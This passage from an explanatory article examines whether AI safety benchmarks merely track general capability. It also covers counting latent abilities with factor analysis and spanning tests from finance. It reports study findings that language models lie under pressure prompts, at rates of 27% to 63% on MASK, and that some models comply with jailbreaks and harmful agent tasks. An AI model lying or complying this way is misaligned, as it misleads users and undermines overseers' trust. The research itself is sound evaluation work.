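Across the chat models, the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher means better calibrated, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU. A measure based only on the first term had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is misleading when used to compare models, but researchers can still use it to compare calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy hardly changes.

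### A different model pool can change the answer

In an online discussion of the study, one reader objected that the correlations reflect how AI has progressed so far and are weak evidence about the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. If developers start removing hazardous knowledge from their strongest models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive without any change to the test. A benchmark designer could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

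One author agreed that the correlations are not causal and depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point for asking which safety problems will persist as models grow. The author thought the method made most sense for models with the same kind of training, or even from the same family.

One difference between chat and base models supports the objection. Ren and colleagues report that the results generally change little between the two, except for resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Its correlation with general capability was −0.79 for base models and −0.31 for chat models. Base models have had no training in refusing, so the more capable ones presumably gave more usable answers to harmful requests.

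Correlations across a small pool of models can be badly misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks of agent safety. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless correlated with MMLU at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at 0.16 across 20. The same share correlated with refusing harmful tasks at −0.64 across seven models, an apparent trade-off, but at 0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

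The correlation also depended on the scoring method. On the same 20 models, R-Judge's correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to harmless and unsafe records. So a benchmark can appear to measure capability or something separate, depending on which score the researcher reports.

Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between developers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, includes a few such comparisons. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. These gaps suggest that the more capable models were little better at avoiding harm on this test, though a few pairs cannot establish a trend.

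### The choice of capability benchmarks

The reader in the online discussion also asked why the index uses a principal component rather than a plain average. The author replied that the component gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but that an average would probably lead to similar conclusions. This is very likely right, since all 12 benchmarks correlated with the chat models' index at 0.6 or more.

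The choice of benchmarks in the index matters more. All 12 are question-and-answer or text-completion tests, and a safety benchmark for agents may depend on skills they do not cover. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and found that this measure correlated at 0.60 with success on simulated customer-service tasks. Adjusting for such scores would therefore leave much of the variation in agents' abilities unexplained.

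Studies disagree on which benchmarks measure capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency towards dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found only a weak correlation between its scores and ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It treats these ratings as a measure of general capability. Ren and colleagues classed the same platform, then called Chatbot Arena, as an alignment benchmark and found that it correlated with their index at 0.62. A weak correlation with LMArena therefore does not prove a weak correlation with what other researchers call capability.

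### Properties that improve with capability

A property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability. If more capable models give fewer false answers to medical questions, patients benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues do not dispute this. They argue that safety researchers should leave problems that scaling is likely to solve to the people already building larger models, and spend their own effort elsewhere. They criticize benchmarks that developers try to improve on, but exempt those meant to diagnose whether a model has reached some threshold.

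They go further and say that training methods should ideally tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. Suppose a developer found such a method for honesty. A valid honesty test would then correlate strongly with capability, but so would a test that actually measured knowledge, and no one could tell the two apart from the correlation alone.

Researchers can run an experiment in which they apply a safety method to one model and check whether its safety score rises while its capability index stays the same. Ren and colleagues accept the logic of such controls but doubt that a norm of using them would last. They note that early research on image classifiers used robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later studies dropped them.

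### Low correlations and noise

A benchmark can also correlate weakly with capability because it measures nothing well. Random error in a test reduces its correlation with everything else. If a safety property correlates with capability at 0.80, but only a quarter of the variation in the test's scores reflects that property and the rest is random error, the expected correlation is 0.80 × √0.25, or 0.40. A bad test of a capability could therefore almost pass as a separate safety measure. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. But they also encourage designers to aim for low correlations, and the easiest way to lower a correlation is to add noise.

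The estimates are imprecise. If the 26 chat models are treated as independent, the 95% interval around Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 runs from about −0.06 to 0.64. The true uncertainty is greater because eight of the models belong to the same family, Qwen.

To show that a correlation is negligible, a researcher has to reject the null hypothesis that it is large enough to matter, as with the safety limits discussed earlier. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out of medical answers, ran this kind of test on the correlation between the intensity of safety training and the size of the omissions it was expected to cause. Across five models, the correlation was 0.10, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.85, so the data could not rule out a strong relationship in either direction. Even if the observed correlation were exactly zero, showing that the true value lies between −0.3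 and 0.3 would take about 32 independent models, and few safety benchmarks have results for that many.

### Removing capability from two safety scores

If two safety scores rise and fall together, they may measure the same disposition, or both may track capability. A *partial correlation* estimates how strongly they would be related among models of equal capability. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.70 each with the capability index. The partial correlation is

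(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.11 / 0.51 ≈ 0.22.

The 0.49 subtracted in the numerator is the correlation the two scores would have if capability were their only link. The 0.51 in the denominator is the share of each score's variation that capability does not explain. So most of the correlation between these two scores is a by-product of capability.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that gives the same number. The researcher predicts each score from capability with a linear regression, then correlates the two sets of prediction errors. For a rank version, the researcher first converts all the variables to ranks.

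The remaining correlation of 0.22 is weak evidence of a shared disposition. With 20 independent models, its 95% interval would run from about −0.26 to 0.61. It could also reflect differences in capability that the index doesn't capture. If 20% of the variation in the index is random error, the true correlations with capability are about 0.78, not 0.70, and the partial correlation falls to about −0.03.

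Wang and colleagues found one link between two safety scores that capability does not seem to explain. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes. Across 19 models, its safety score had a partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreak prompts, after adjustment for MMLU and GPQA. The interval, which accounts for similarity among models from the same developer, ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Capability had a correlation of only 0.08 with the jailbreak score, so it could hardly have produced the agreement. The two scores would be expected to agree because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

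AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so weak models may score well because they are incompetent, as in BLIND-ACT. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared directly, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score and one of the lowest GPQA scores. Adjusting for GPQA, which tests knowledge of science, may not remove an advantage that comes from being bad at using tools.

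### Removing model size

The same calculation works for other suspected common causes, such as release date or model size. Size is an obvious candidate because Ren and colleagues' index for base models had a correlation of 0.97 with the computing power used in training.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined how size affects the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles and language tasks. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a floor to account for lucky guesses. Subtracting these predictions from the scores lowered the average correlation between subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

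Model size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in the individual subtasks, and three-quarters of the average correlation remained after adjusting for size. These figures support a weaker conclusion than that of Kearns, who argues that a general ability found in such data is best understood as a stand-in for size. The number of parameters also omits how much data a developer trained the model on and how good the data were, both of which affect capability. If a safety score still differs between models after adjusting for parameters, the differences may therefore be due to capability.

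Kearns's *structured capabilities model* builds size into the estimate of what each model can do. It has two steps:

- Each of five unobserved capabilities depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, plus a part that differs between models of equal size.
- Each benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of the capabilities, plus an error specific to that benchmark, and follows an S-shaped curve.

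An ordinary latent factor model lacks the first step. The capability index uses principal components, which have no separate term for errors specific to one benchmark, so a benchmark's quirks can affect the estimated capability.

In an ordinary linear model, one latent factor accounted for 72% of the variation the subtasks shared. In the structured model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but no term for size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

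Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a subtask left out of the analysis. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, versus 1.47 for a method based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the improvement came from a single subtask. The structured model is a sensible way to account for both size and measurement error, but it has not yet shown a clear practical advantage. Kearns did not apply it to safety benchmarks.

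### Separating honesty from accuracy by design

Statistical adjustment tries to remove the effect of capability after scoring. The alternative is to design a test on which capability does not raise the score. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this for honesty in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define lying as stating something that contradicts one's own belief, intending the listener to accept it. A model that repeats a falsehood it "believes" is therefore inaccurate but not dishonest.

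Each of the roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A *pressure prompt* gives the model a situation where a false statement would serve some goal. The model also answers three separate, neutral prompts about the same proposition, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. A judge model extracts the position taken in each answer. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Honesty is measured by comparing the answer under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

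Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. Among ten prominent models, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. The automated pipeline agreed with human labels on 86% of 150 examples, which is good enough to detect differences this large but not small gaps between models.

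The design removes the reward for knowledge, but the score still depends on capability. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, and an answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts a consistent belief. Ren and colleagues also found that larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often. Suppose a small model has a consistent belief on 50% of examples and a large one on 90%, and each lies in 40% of those cases. The small model's honesty score is 80% and the large one's is 64%, although both contradict their beliefs at the same rate. Part of the −0.60 could therefore reflect a growing ability to hold consistent beliefs. Excluding examples without a consistent belief would remove this effect, as Ren and colleagues did in an analysis of why some models lie more than others.

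MASK may also measure obedience. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. One asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and another asks it directly for misinformation. A model that writes the text may just be following instructions. But lying was also common in the other categories, so obedience to explicit requests for falsehoods can't fully explain it. Comparing MASK scores with scores for instruction-following and for compliance with harmful requests would show how much of the variation in honesty can be explained by obedience.

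## Counting the distinct abilities behind capability benchmarks

A capability index loses little information if its benchmarks all measure nearly the same ability, but a lot if they measure several abilities that vary separately. Since 2023, researchers have tried to count these abilities with methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests. Their counts range from one to eight, and most of the disagreement is about how to count and which models to include.

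### Principal components

The count starts from a *correlation matrix*, a table with the benchmarks as both rows and columns. Each cell gives the correlation between two benchmarks' scores across the model pool, and the diagonal contains ones. Ten benchmarks form 45 pairs, which is too many correlations to take in at a glance.

*Principal component analysis* gives every benchmark a variance of 1, so ten benchmarks have a total variance of 10. The first principal component, which Ren and colleagues used as their capability index, is the weighted sum of the benchmarks with the largest variance when the squared weights must add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among the weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are ten. The variance of each component is an *eigenvalue* of the correlation matrix, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks.

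Suppose every pair of ten benchmarks correlates at 0.7. All ten then have the same weight in the first component, and its variance is the sum of the 100 cells divided by 10:

(10 × 1 + 90 × 0.7) / 10 = 7.3.

The first component therefore explains 73% of the variance across the ten benchmarks, and the other nine components have eigenvalues of 0.3 each. This percentage is hard to interpret without the number of benchmarks, because the first component also explains 73% of the variance in just two benchmarks that correlate at only 0.46.

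Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, summarise all the eigenvalues in one number, the *effective dimension*:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

This equals 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance, and 10 if ten components share it equally. In the example it is 10² / (7.3² + 9 × 0.3²) = 100 / 54.1, or about 1.85.

The effective dimension is better read as a measure of how evenly the variance is spread than as a count of abilities. One ability plus some random error in each benchmark would produce exactly this matrix, whose effective dimension is nearly two. Sha and Zhao call their measure an upper bound because the error in pass-or-fail scores inflates it. But it can also be too low. If ten benchmarks measured one ability perfectly and an eleventh measured an unrelated one perfectly, the nonzero eigenvalues would be 10 and 1, and the effective dimension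 would be 121/101, or about 1.2, even though there are two abilities.

### Factor analysis

Principal components are sums of the scores themselves, errors included. *Factor analysis* instead divides each benchmark's variance into a part it shares with the other benchmarks and a part unique to it, which includes random error. With one latent factor, the model is

score = loading × latent factor + unique part.

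In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Ten benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7 fit this model exactly, with loadings of √0.7, or about 0.84. The latent factor accounts for 70% of the variance, compared with 73% for the first principal component, which also includes some of the variation unique to each benchmark. The gap is larger when benchmarks are few and weakly related. For three benchmarks that all correlate at 0.3, the factor accounts for 30% and the component for 53%.

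The method also affects what remains after an analyst removes the general part. If one latent factor explains all the correlations between benchmarks, factor analysis leaves parts that are uncorrelated. Subtracting the first principal component instead leaves parts with negative correlations, because their weighted sum must be zero. For five equally correlated benchmarks, each of these correlations is exactly −0.25.

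*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component carried 90% of the variance. After that component was removed, the average correlation between benchmarks was −0.24. Krakauer interpreted the negative correlations as trade-offs, with gains in one ability coming at the expense of another, but removing the first component would produce almost the same average without any trade-offs.

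The leftovers for MATH and GPQA correlated at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, at 0.53. The leftovers for GSM8K and GPQA correlated at −0.80. The benchmarks may well fall into two groups, one for hard reasoning and one for routine execution, though 19 models is a small sample for establishing this.

With two or more latent factors, many different sets of loadings reproduce the correlation matrix equally well. Analysts can move between these sets by "rotating" the factors, which means replacing them with mixtures of one another. They usually choose the rotation in which each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, and then name each factor after the benchmarks with the highest loadings on it.

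Factor names can be broader than the loadings justify. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight latent factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and used language models to propose names for them. The factor they called "social and ethical judgment" had its highest loadings on a test of recognising toxic comments (0.38) and on MMLU (0.33). Squaring the first loading shows that the factor accounts for only 14% of the variance in the toxic-comment test.

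Maimon and colleagues argue that factor analysis gives more useful results than principal component analysis. Across 13 models, the average of their eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human preference ratings, compared with 0.28 for the equivalent from principal component analysis. A plain average of the benchmark scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86.

### Rules for how many factors to keep

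An analyst who has ten eigenvalues still has to decide how many reflect something real.

**Kaiser's rule** keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component explains more variance than a single benchmark does. In the example with correlations of 0.7, the rule correctly keeps one component. But chance correlations in a small model pool can also push eigenvalues above 1. If 60 models had random scores on 44 benchmarks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1. The number is smaller when a strong general factor accounts for much of the variance.

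A **scree plot** shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst keeps those before the curve flattens. Where it flattens is often a matter of opinion. The Hull method balances fit against the number of factors more formally. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used it to choose three factors in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*.

Some analysts keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Maimon and colleagues combined an 85% threshold with Kaiser's rule. Used alone, such a threshold can badly overcount abilities. In the example, it would keep five components, four of which contain only variation unique to individual benchmarks.

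**Parallel analysis** compares the eigenvalues with those from shuffled data. The analyst shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, which destroys the correlations between benchmarks, and repeats this thousands of times. The second component counts as real only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the second eigenvalues from the shuffled data. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49. Kaiser's rule would keep this component, but parallel analysis would not, because the threshold from the shuffled data was 1.92.

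Parallel analysis can also miss factors. A strong general factor leaves little variance for the rest, so a real second factor may fall below the level expected from noise. This seems to have happened in Ilić and Gignac (2023), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Parallel analysis of 591 models on 12 tests indicated one factor, but a one-factor model scored 0.81 on a fit index, below the 0.95 they required. They reached an acceptable fit by adding a second, smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and separate links between three pairs of very similar tests.

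Another approach is to test each candidate structure on data not used to fit it. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six structures this way, using over 4,000 models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks. The most flexible structure reproduced the correlations best but predicted held-out answers poorly, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They preferred a structure with one general factor plus a specific factor for each benchmark, which scored 0.95.

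However, a structure with six unrelated factors and no general factor also scored 0.95 on held-out prediction, so that test ruled out an overfitted structure but did not establish the general factor. The evidence for a general factor is that the benchmarks correlate in ways that six unrelated factors cannot reproduce.

### The published counts

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. This is the largest recent pool of models outside the open-model leaderboards. One latent factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores. The table compares this result with the others.

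| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | Three correlated factors, 82% of the variance together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then model fit | A general factor (66%) and a smaller one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and an 85% threshold | Eight factors |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor (75%) |
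| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis | One component (90%) |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | One general factor and six specific ones |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | None needed | Effective dimension of 1.7 |

Some of these results are compatible. The three factors Burnell and colleagues found were comprehension, reasoning and "language modelling", the ability to predict the next word of a text. These factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could link them at a higher level. Hardy and colleagues assigned one specific factor to each of the six benchmarks in advance, so they did not discover six specific abilities.

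The choice of benchmarks explains some of the remaining differences. The language-modelling factor rested on four tests of next-word prediction. The six-benchmark leaderboard had no tests of this kind, so the factor couldn't appear in an analysis of it. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, correlated at −0.50 with the language-modelling factor and 0.44 with the reasoning factor, so the two factors behaved quite differently in that pool. But the overall factor model fitted poorly, as one would expect with about as many tests as language models.

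Overlapping benchmarks have the opposite effect. Nine of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used are parts of MMLU, and their three composite scores for specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99. The general factor in their data may therefore partly reflect MMLU's format and sources.

### Why the same benchmarks give different counts

Different counting rules can give different answers on the same data. Sha and Zhao analysed the results of 153 models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. The effective dimension was 29, the highest in their survey of 22 benchmarks, but only eight components exceeded the level expected from shuffled data. When they split the models into random halves, only the first component clearly reappeared in both, and the second did so less reliably. They concluded that two or three dimensions are reproducible.

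Maimon and colleagues tested their eight factors by removing 30% of the models at random, and the factors changed little. This is a fairly mild test because every model in each reduced pool is also in the full one. Fitting the factors separately in two halves of the pool and comparing them would be a harder test, particularly with 30 models in each half.

**The spread of model sizes** has a large effect on the effective dimension. Suppose size accounts for 60% of the variation in each of ten benchmarks, and the scores of equally large models correlate at 0.25. In a pool of all sizes, the correlation is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance, and the effective dimension is 1.85, as before. In a pool of equally large models, the first component of the same ten benchmarks accounts for about a third of the variance, and the effective dimension is 6.4.

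Kearns adjusted for model size for this reason. Release date has a similar effect, because later models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from scores on the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Much of the general factor remained, but large differences in size among models released at the same time may explain part of it.

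Model size does not explain every difference between pools. Scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, correlated at about 0.50 across the 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In a subset of 188 well-known models, they correlated at −0.64. This reversal remained after Sha and Zhao adjusted for size, with correlations of 0.32 in the full pool and −0.63 in the subset. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of sizes, but the way the 188 models were selected or trained probably matters more.

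Related models can make a sample seem larger than it is. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, or mergers of several. If one base model happens to be good at mathematics and bad at following instructions, the 50 models derived from it may share that profile, and researchers can mistake it for a general pattern.

Relatedness among models also makes parallel analysis too lenient. For ten benchmarks with purely random scores, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.1 with 4,000 independent models and about 2 with 50. A second eigenvalue of 1.3 would therefore look clearly real with 4,000 models but unremarkable with 50. If 4,000 entries carry only as much information as 50 independent models, the usual procedure sets the threshold too low.

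Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, which they identified mostly by similar names. They got similar results with less strict selections of 1,599 and 2,415 models, so near-duplicates alone probably did not create the general factor. But models with very different names can share a base model.

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base model as a common cause of benchmark scores and adjusts for it. It identifies three linked abilities in data on over 1,500 models from the same leaderboard: general problem-solving, instruction-following and mathematical reasoning. This suggests that differences between base models can hide some of the structure in the scores, although the proposed causal order of the three abilities depends on further assumptions.

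Saturated benchmarks, on which most models score close to the maximum, can distort the count of distinct abilities in either direction. At a score of 95% on 500 questions, random error is about one percentage point. If the true differences between models are also about one point, half of the variance in scores is error, and a correlation of 0.70 with an accurate benchmark falls to about 0.49, which makes the saturated benchmark look more distinct than it is.

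Individual tasks can have the reverse effect, because a task that every model solves no longer distinguishes between them. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair bugs in real software, the effective dimension fell by 28% as the average success rate rose from 25% to 66%. The decline disappeared when Sha and Zhao restricted the analysis to 70 tasks on which the spread of results had changed little, which suggests that it was not caused by the agents becoming more alike.

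Trends over time are hard to judge from small pools of models. Krakauer reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among the seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among the seven from the following six months, and regards this as a real divergence between models. The shares correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71, and with seven models the 95% interval around a single correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.46 to 0.99. The models may have diverged, but seven per period are too few to establish it.

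### One dominant factor, many possible causes

Even if one factor dominates, models may not have a single underlying ability. Psychologists have debated the same question about people since Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of human intelligence in 1904. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, that test scores rise and fall together, from the claim that a single capacity causes it.

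The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised an early objection. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated skills, and each benchmark draws on a random 700 of them. Two benchmarks then share about 490 skills, or 70% of the skills each one uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.7. The correlation matrix for ten such benchmarks has a first eigenvalue of about 7.3 and fits a one-factor model almost perfectly. It is the same matrix as in the earlier example, although there are 1,000 abilities instead of one.

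Abilities may also improve together because of how AI models are developed. A developer with a larger budget can train a bigger model on more data about everything, which improves even unrelated abilities. Improving one ability during training may also improve another, as when better reading helps a model solve mathematics problems written in words. When the shared cause is a larger budget, a developer could in principle improve one ability without the others, but developers seldom build models that way.

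Correlations among finished models can't show which explanation is right, but changing one part of the training would be more informative. If a single ability lay behind every score, an intervention that raised it should raise all the benchmark scores roughly in proportion to their loadings. If training on programming tasks raised only the programming scores, at least part of what the programming benchmarks measure would have to be separate from what the other benchmarks measure.

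Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that capability has separate parts, though they come from comparing existing models rather than from an experiment. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 in the general factor and a slight fall of 0.08 in the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Models that used a chat template, the format for conversational training, were 0.22 lower on the general factor and 1.82 higher on the IFEval factor.

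### Small factors that matter

The share of variance a factor explains also depends on how many benchmarks measure it. Suppose nine benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.7, and a tenth measures something unrelated. The first component, which the nine share, has an eigenvalue of 6.6. The second, which is the tenth benchmark alone, has an eigenvalue of 1, and the remaining eight have eigenvalues of 0.3 each. Kaiser's rule keeps only components with eigenvalues above 1, so it discards the second component, and parallel analysis would normally discard it too. Factor analysis classes all of the tenth benchmark's variance as unique, a category that also includes random error.

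Yet the tenth benchmark may be the only one that adds anything to the first. If someone wrote a second benchmark for the same property and it correlated with the tenth at 0.7, their shared component would have an eigenvalue of 1.7, and both rules would probably keep it. The number of factors therefore depends partly on how many properties have several benchmarks.

Among the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro correlated at 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimension by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark. Someone choosing a model to carry out detailed instructions would lose more by dropping IFEval than by dropping MMLU-Pro, even though MMLU-Pro is closer to what the six scores have in common.

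An average can also hide large differences on a single benchmark. The model with the best average on the leaderboard ranked 441st of 4,576 on MATH. These differences may be greater among stronger models. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and analysed them in groups of 500, the effective dimension was about 1.4 among upper-middle models and 2.5 among the strongest.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a possible separate ability outside the ten benchmarks in their factor analysis. Across ten models, scores on their picture-based version of Raven's matrices, a classic test in which people complete a visual pattern, correlated at only 0.09 with a general average (95% interval −0.57 to 0.68). Across six models, they correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract patterns (95% interval 0.20 to 0.99). Both estimates are very uncertain, but a distinct ability should correlate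 weakly with general capability and strongly with a similar test, whereas random error would produce only the weak correlation.

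## Testing whether a new score adds to the old ones

A score that correlates weakly with a general average may measure something new or something another benchmark already measures. A *spanning test* compares a new measure with a set of old ones at once. Financial economists routinely use such tests because investors gain nothing from a return factor that merely combines known ones.

### The spanning regression

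The usual test is a regression of the new factor's monthly returns on the returns of the existing factors:

new return = a + b₁ × (return 1) + b₂ × (return 2) + … + e.

The slopes b₁, b₂ and so on measure how the new factor moves with each old one, and e is the movement in a given month that the old factors do not explain. Since e averages zero, the intercept a is the part of the new factor's average return that the old factors do not explain. Suppose a new factor earns 0.40% a month and has slopes of 0.5 and 0.8 on two old factors, which earn 0.40% and 0.25%. The old factors then account for 0.5 × 0.40% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 0.40%, so the intercept is zero. An investor could earn the same average return by holding the two old factors in those amounts, without the extra risk from e.

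If the intercept a is not zero, adding the new factor improves the best trade-off between return and risk. The square of the best Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) rises by a² divided by the variance of the residual e. A small intercept can therefore be valuable if the old factors explain nearly all of the new factor's variation.

In *A Five-Factor Asset Pricing Model*, Fama and French (2014) applied this test to the value factor from their own three-factor model. They added profitability and investment factors to the original market, size and value factors. The investment factor compares companies that invest little with companies that invest a lot. They regressed each of the five factors on the other four, using US returns from July 1963 to December 2013. The market's intercept was about 0.80% a month, and those of size, profitability and investment were all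 more than three standard errors from zero. The intercept for value was −0.04% a month, with a t-statistic of −0.47. Two other ways of constructing the factors gave intercepts for value of 0.00% and 0.02%.

The value factor had a large average return over the period, but its exposure to the other factors, mainly profitability and investment, accounted for all of it. Fama and French concluded that value was redundant for describing average returns, and warned that the result might be specific to their sample. The estimate of value's remaining return is also less precise than it looks. The t-statistic implies a standard error of about 0.085 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.21% to 0.13% a month. The upper end is about 1.5% a year, which many investors would want.

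If two factors are near-copies, each will have an intercept close to zero when the other is in the regression. The test then shows that one of them is unnecessary but not which one. Here, profitability and investment still had nonzero intercepts with value in the regression, so value was the one to drop.

### Choosing what to control for

The result of a spanning test depends on which old factors are in the regression. Feng, Giglio and Xiu (2020), in *Taming the Factor Zoo*, give the example of a "seasonality" factor, based on how stocks performed in the same calendar month of earlier years. Against the three-factor model, its intercept had a t-statistic of 2.06. When they added momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, the t-statistic fell to −0.87.

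A researcher who picks the controls can, deliberately or not, pick ones that make a new factor look useful. Controlling for every known factor avoids that choice, but the estimates become very noisy with more than a hundred controls. A common compromise is LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero, leaving a short list of variables.

The short list is unreliable. When Feng and colleagues repeated the selection with 200 random splits of the data, only the size factor, out of 135 candidates, appeared in more than 70% of the lists. LASSO may also drop an old factor that explains little of the returns but closely resembles the new one, so the new factor gets credit for what the old one explains.

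Their solution, *double selection*, has three steps:

1. LASSO picks the old factors that best explain why some of 750 stock portfolios earn more than others.
2. A second LASSO picks the old factors whose covariances with the portfolios most resemble those of the new factor.
3. An ordinary regression explains the portfolios' average returns using the new factor and all the old factors picked in either step. The new factor adds something if its coefficient differs significantly from zero.

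The second step usually keeps factors that the first would miss. In their data, the first step selected four factors and the second selected between 20 and 80.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to 15 factors published between 2012 and 2016, using the 135 earlier factors in their collection of 150 as possible controls. The table shows how many of the 15 were significant at the 10% level under each choice of controls.

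| Controls | New factors that add something |
|---|---|
| The three Fama–French factors | 9 |
| Factors from the first selection only | 1 |
| Factors from both selections | 5 |
| All 135 earlier factors | 1 |

Only one factor, based on convertible debt, succeeded under the first selection, and it was not among the five that passed double selection. The second step therefore changed which factors succeeded as well as how many.

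Two of the five factors that passed are versions of profitability built by different research teams. Both passed because Feng and colleagues compared them with factors published before 2012, not with each other. Testing new measures against old ones can't show that the new ones differ from each other.

They also ran the test year by year from 1994, comparing each new factor only with its predecessors. Of 125 factors, 17 would have counted as useful. If all 125 had been redundant, about six would still have passed a 5% threshold by chance, so some of the 17 may be redundant too.

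An evaluator who tests a new AI safety score can make the same mistake when choosing controls. Suppose the new score measures whether agents stay within their instructions, and the evaluator wants to know if it helps predict incidents. The benchmarks that best predict incidents might not include an existing test of instruction-following. If the evaluator controls only for those benchmarks, the new score could look useful even if it only repeats what the omitted test measures.

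### Themes and smaller sets

Another way to shorten a long list of factors is to group them first. Jensen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the 153 factors in their replication study into 13 themes by how closely the factors' returns moved together. The value theme, for example, contains factors built from different valuation ratios. In a simulation calibrated to their data, they set the correlation between factors at 0.58 within a theme and 0.02 across themes.

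They then built one portfolio per theme and calculated the mix of the 13 with the best trade-off between return and risk. A theme has a weight of zero in this mix exactly when its spanning intercept against the other 12 is zero. Ten themes had significantly positive weights. The exceptions were size, profitability and investment.

This is nearly the reverse of Fama and French's result, in which profitability and investment made value redundant. The two studies used different factors, and the 13 themes include several that the five-factor model lacks. A measure can be redundant in one set and useful in another, so a claim of redundancy means little without a list of the measures compared.

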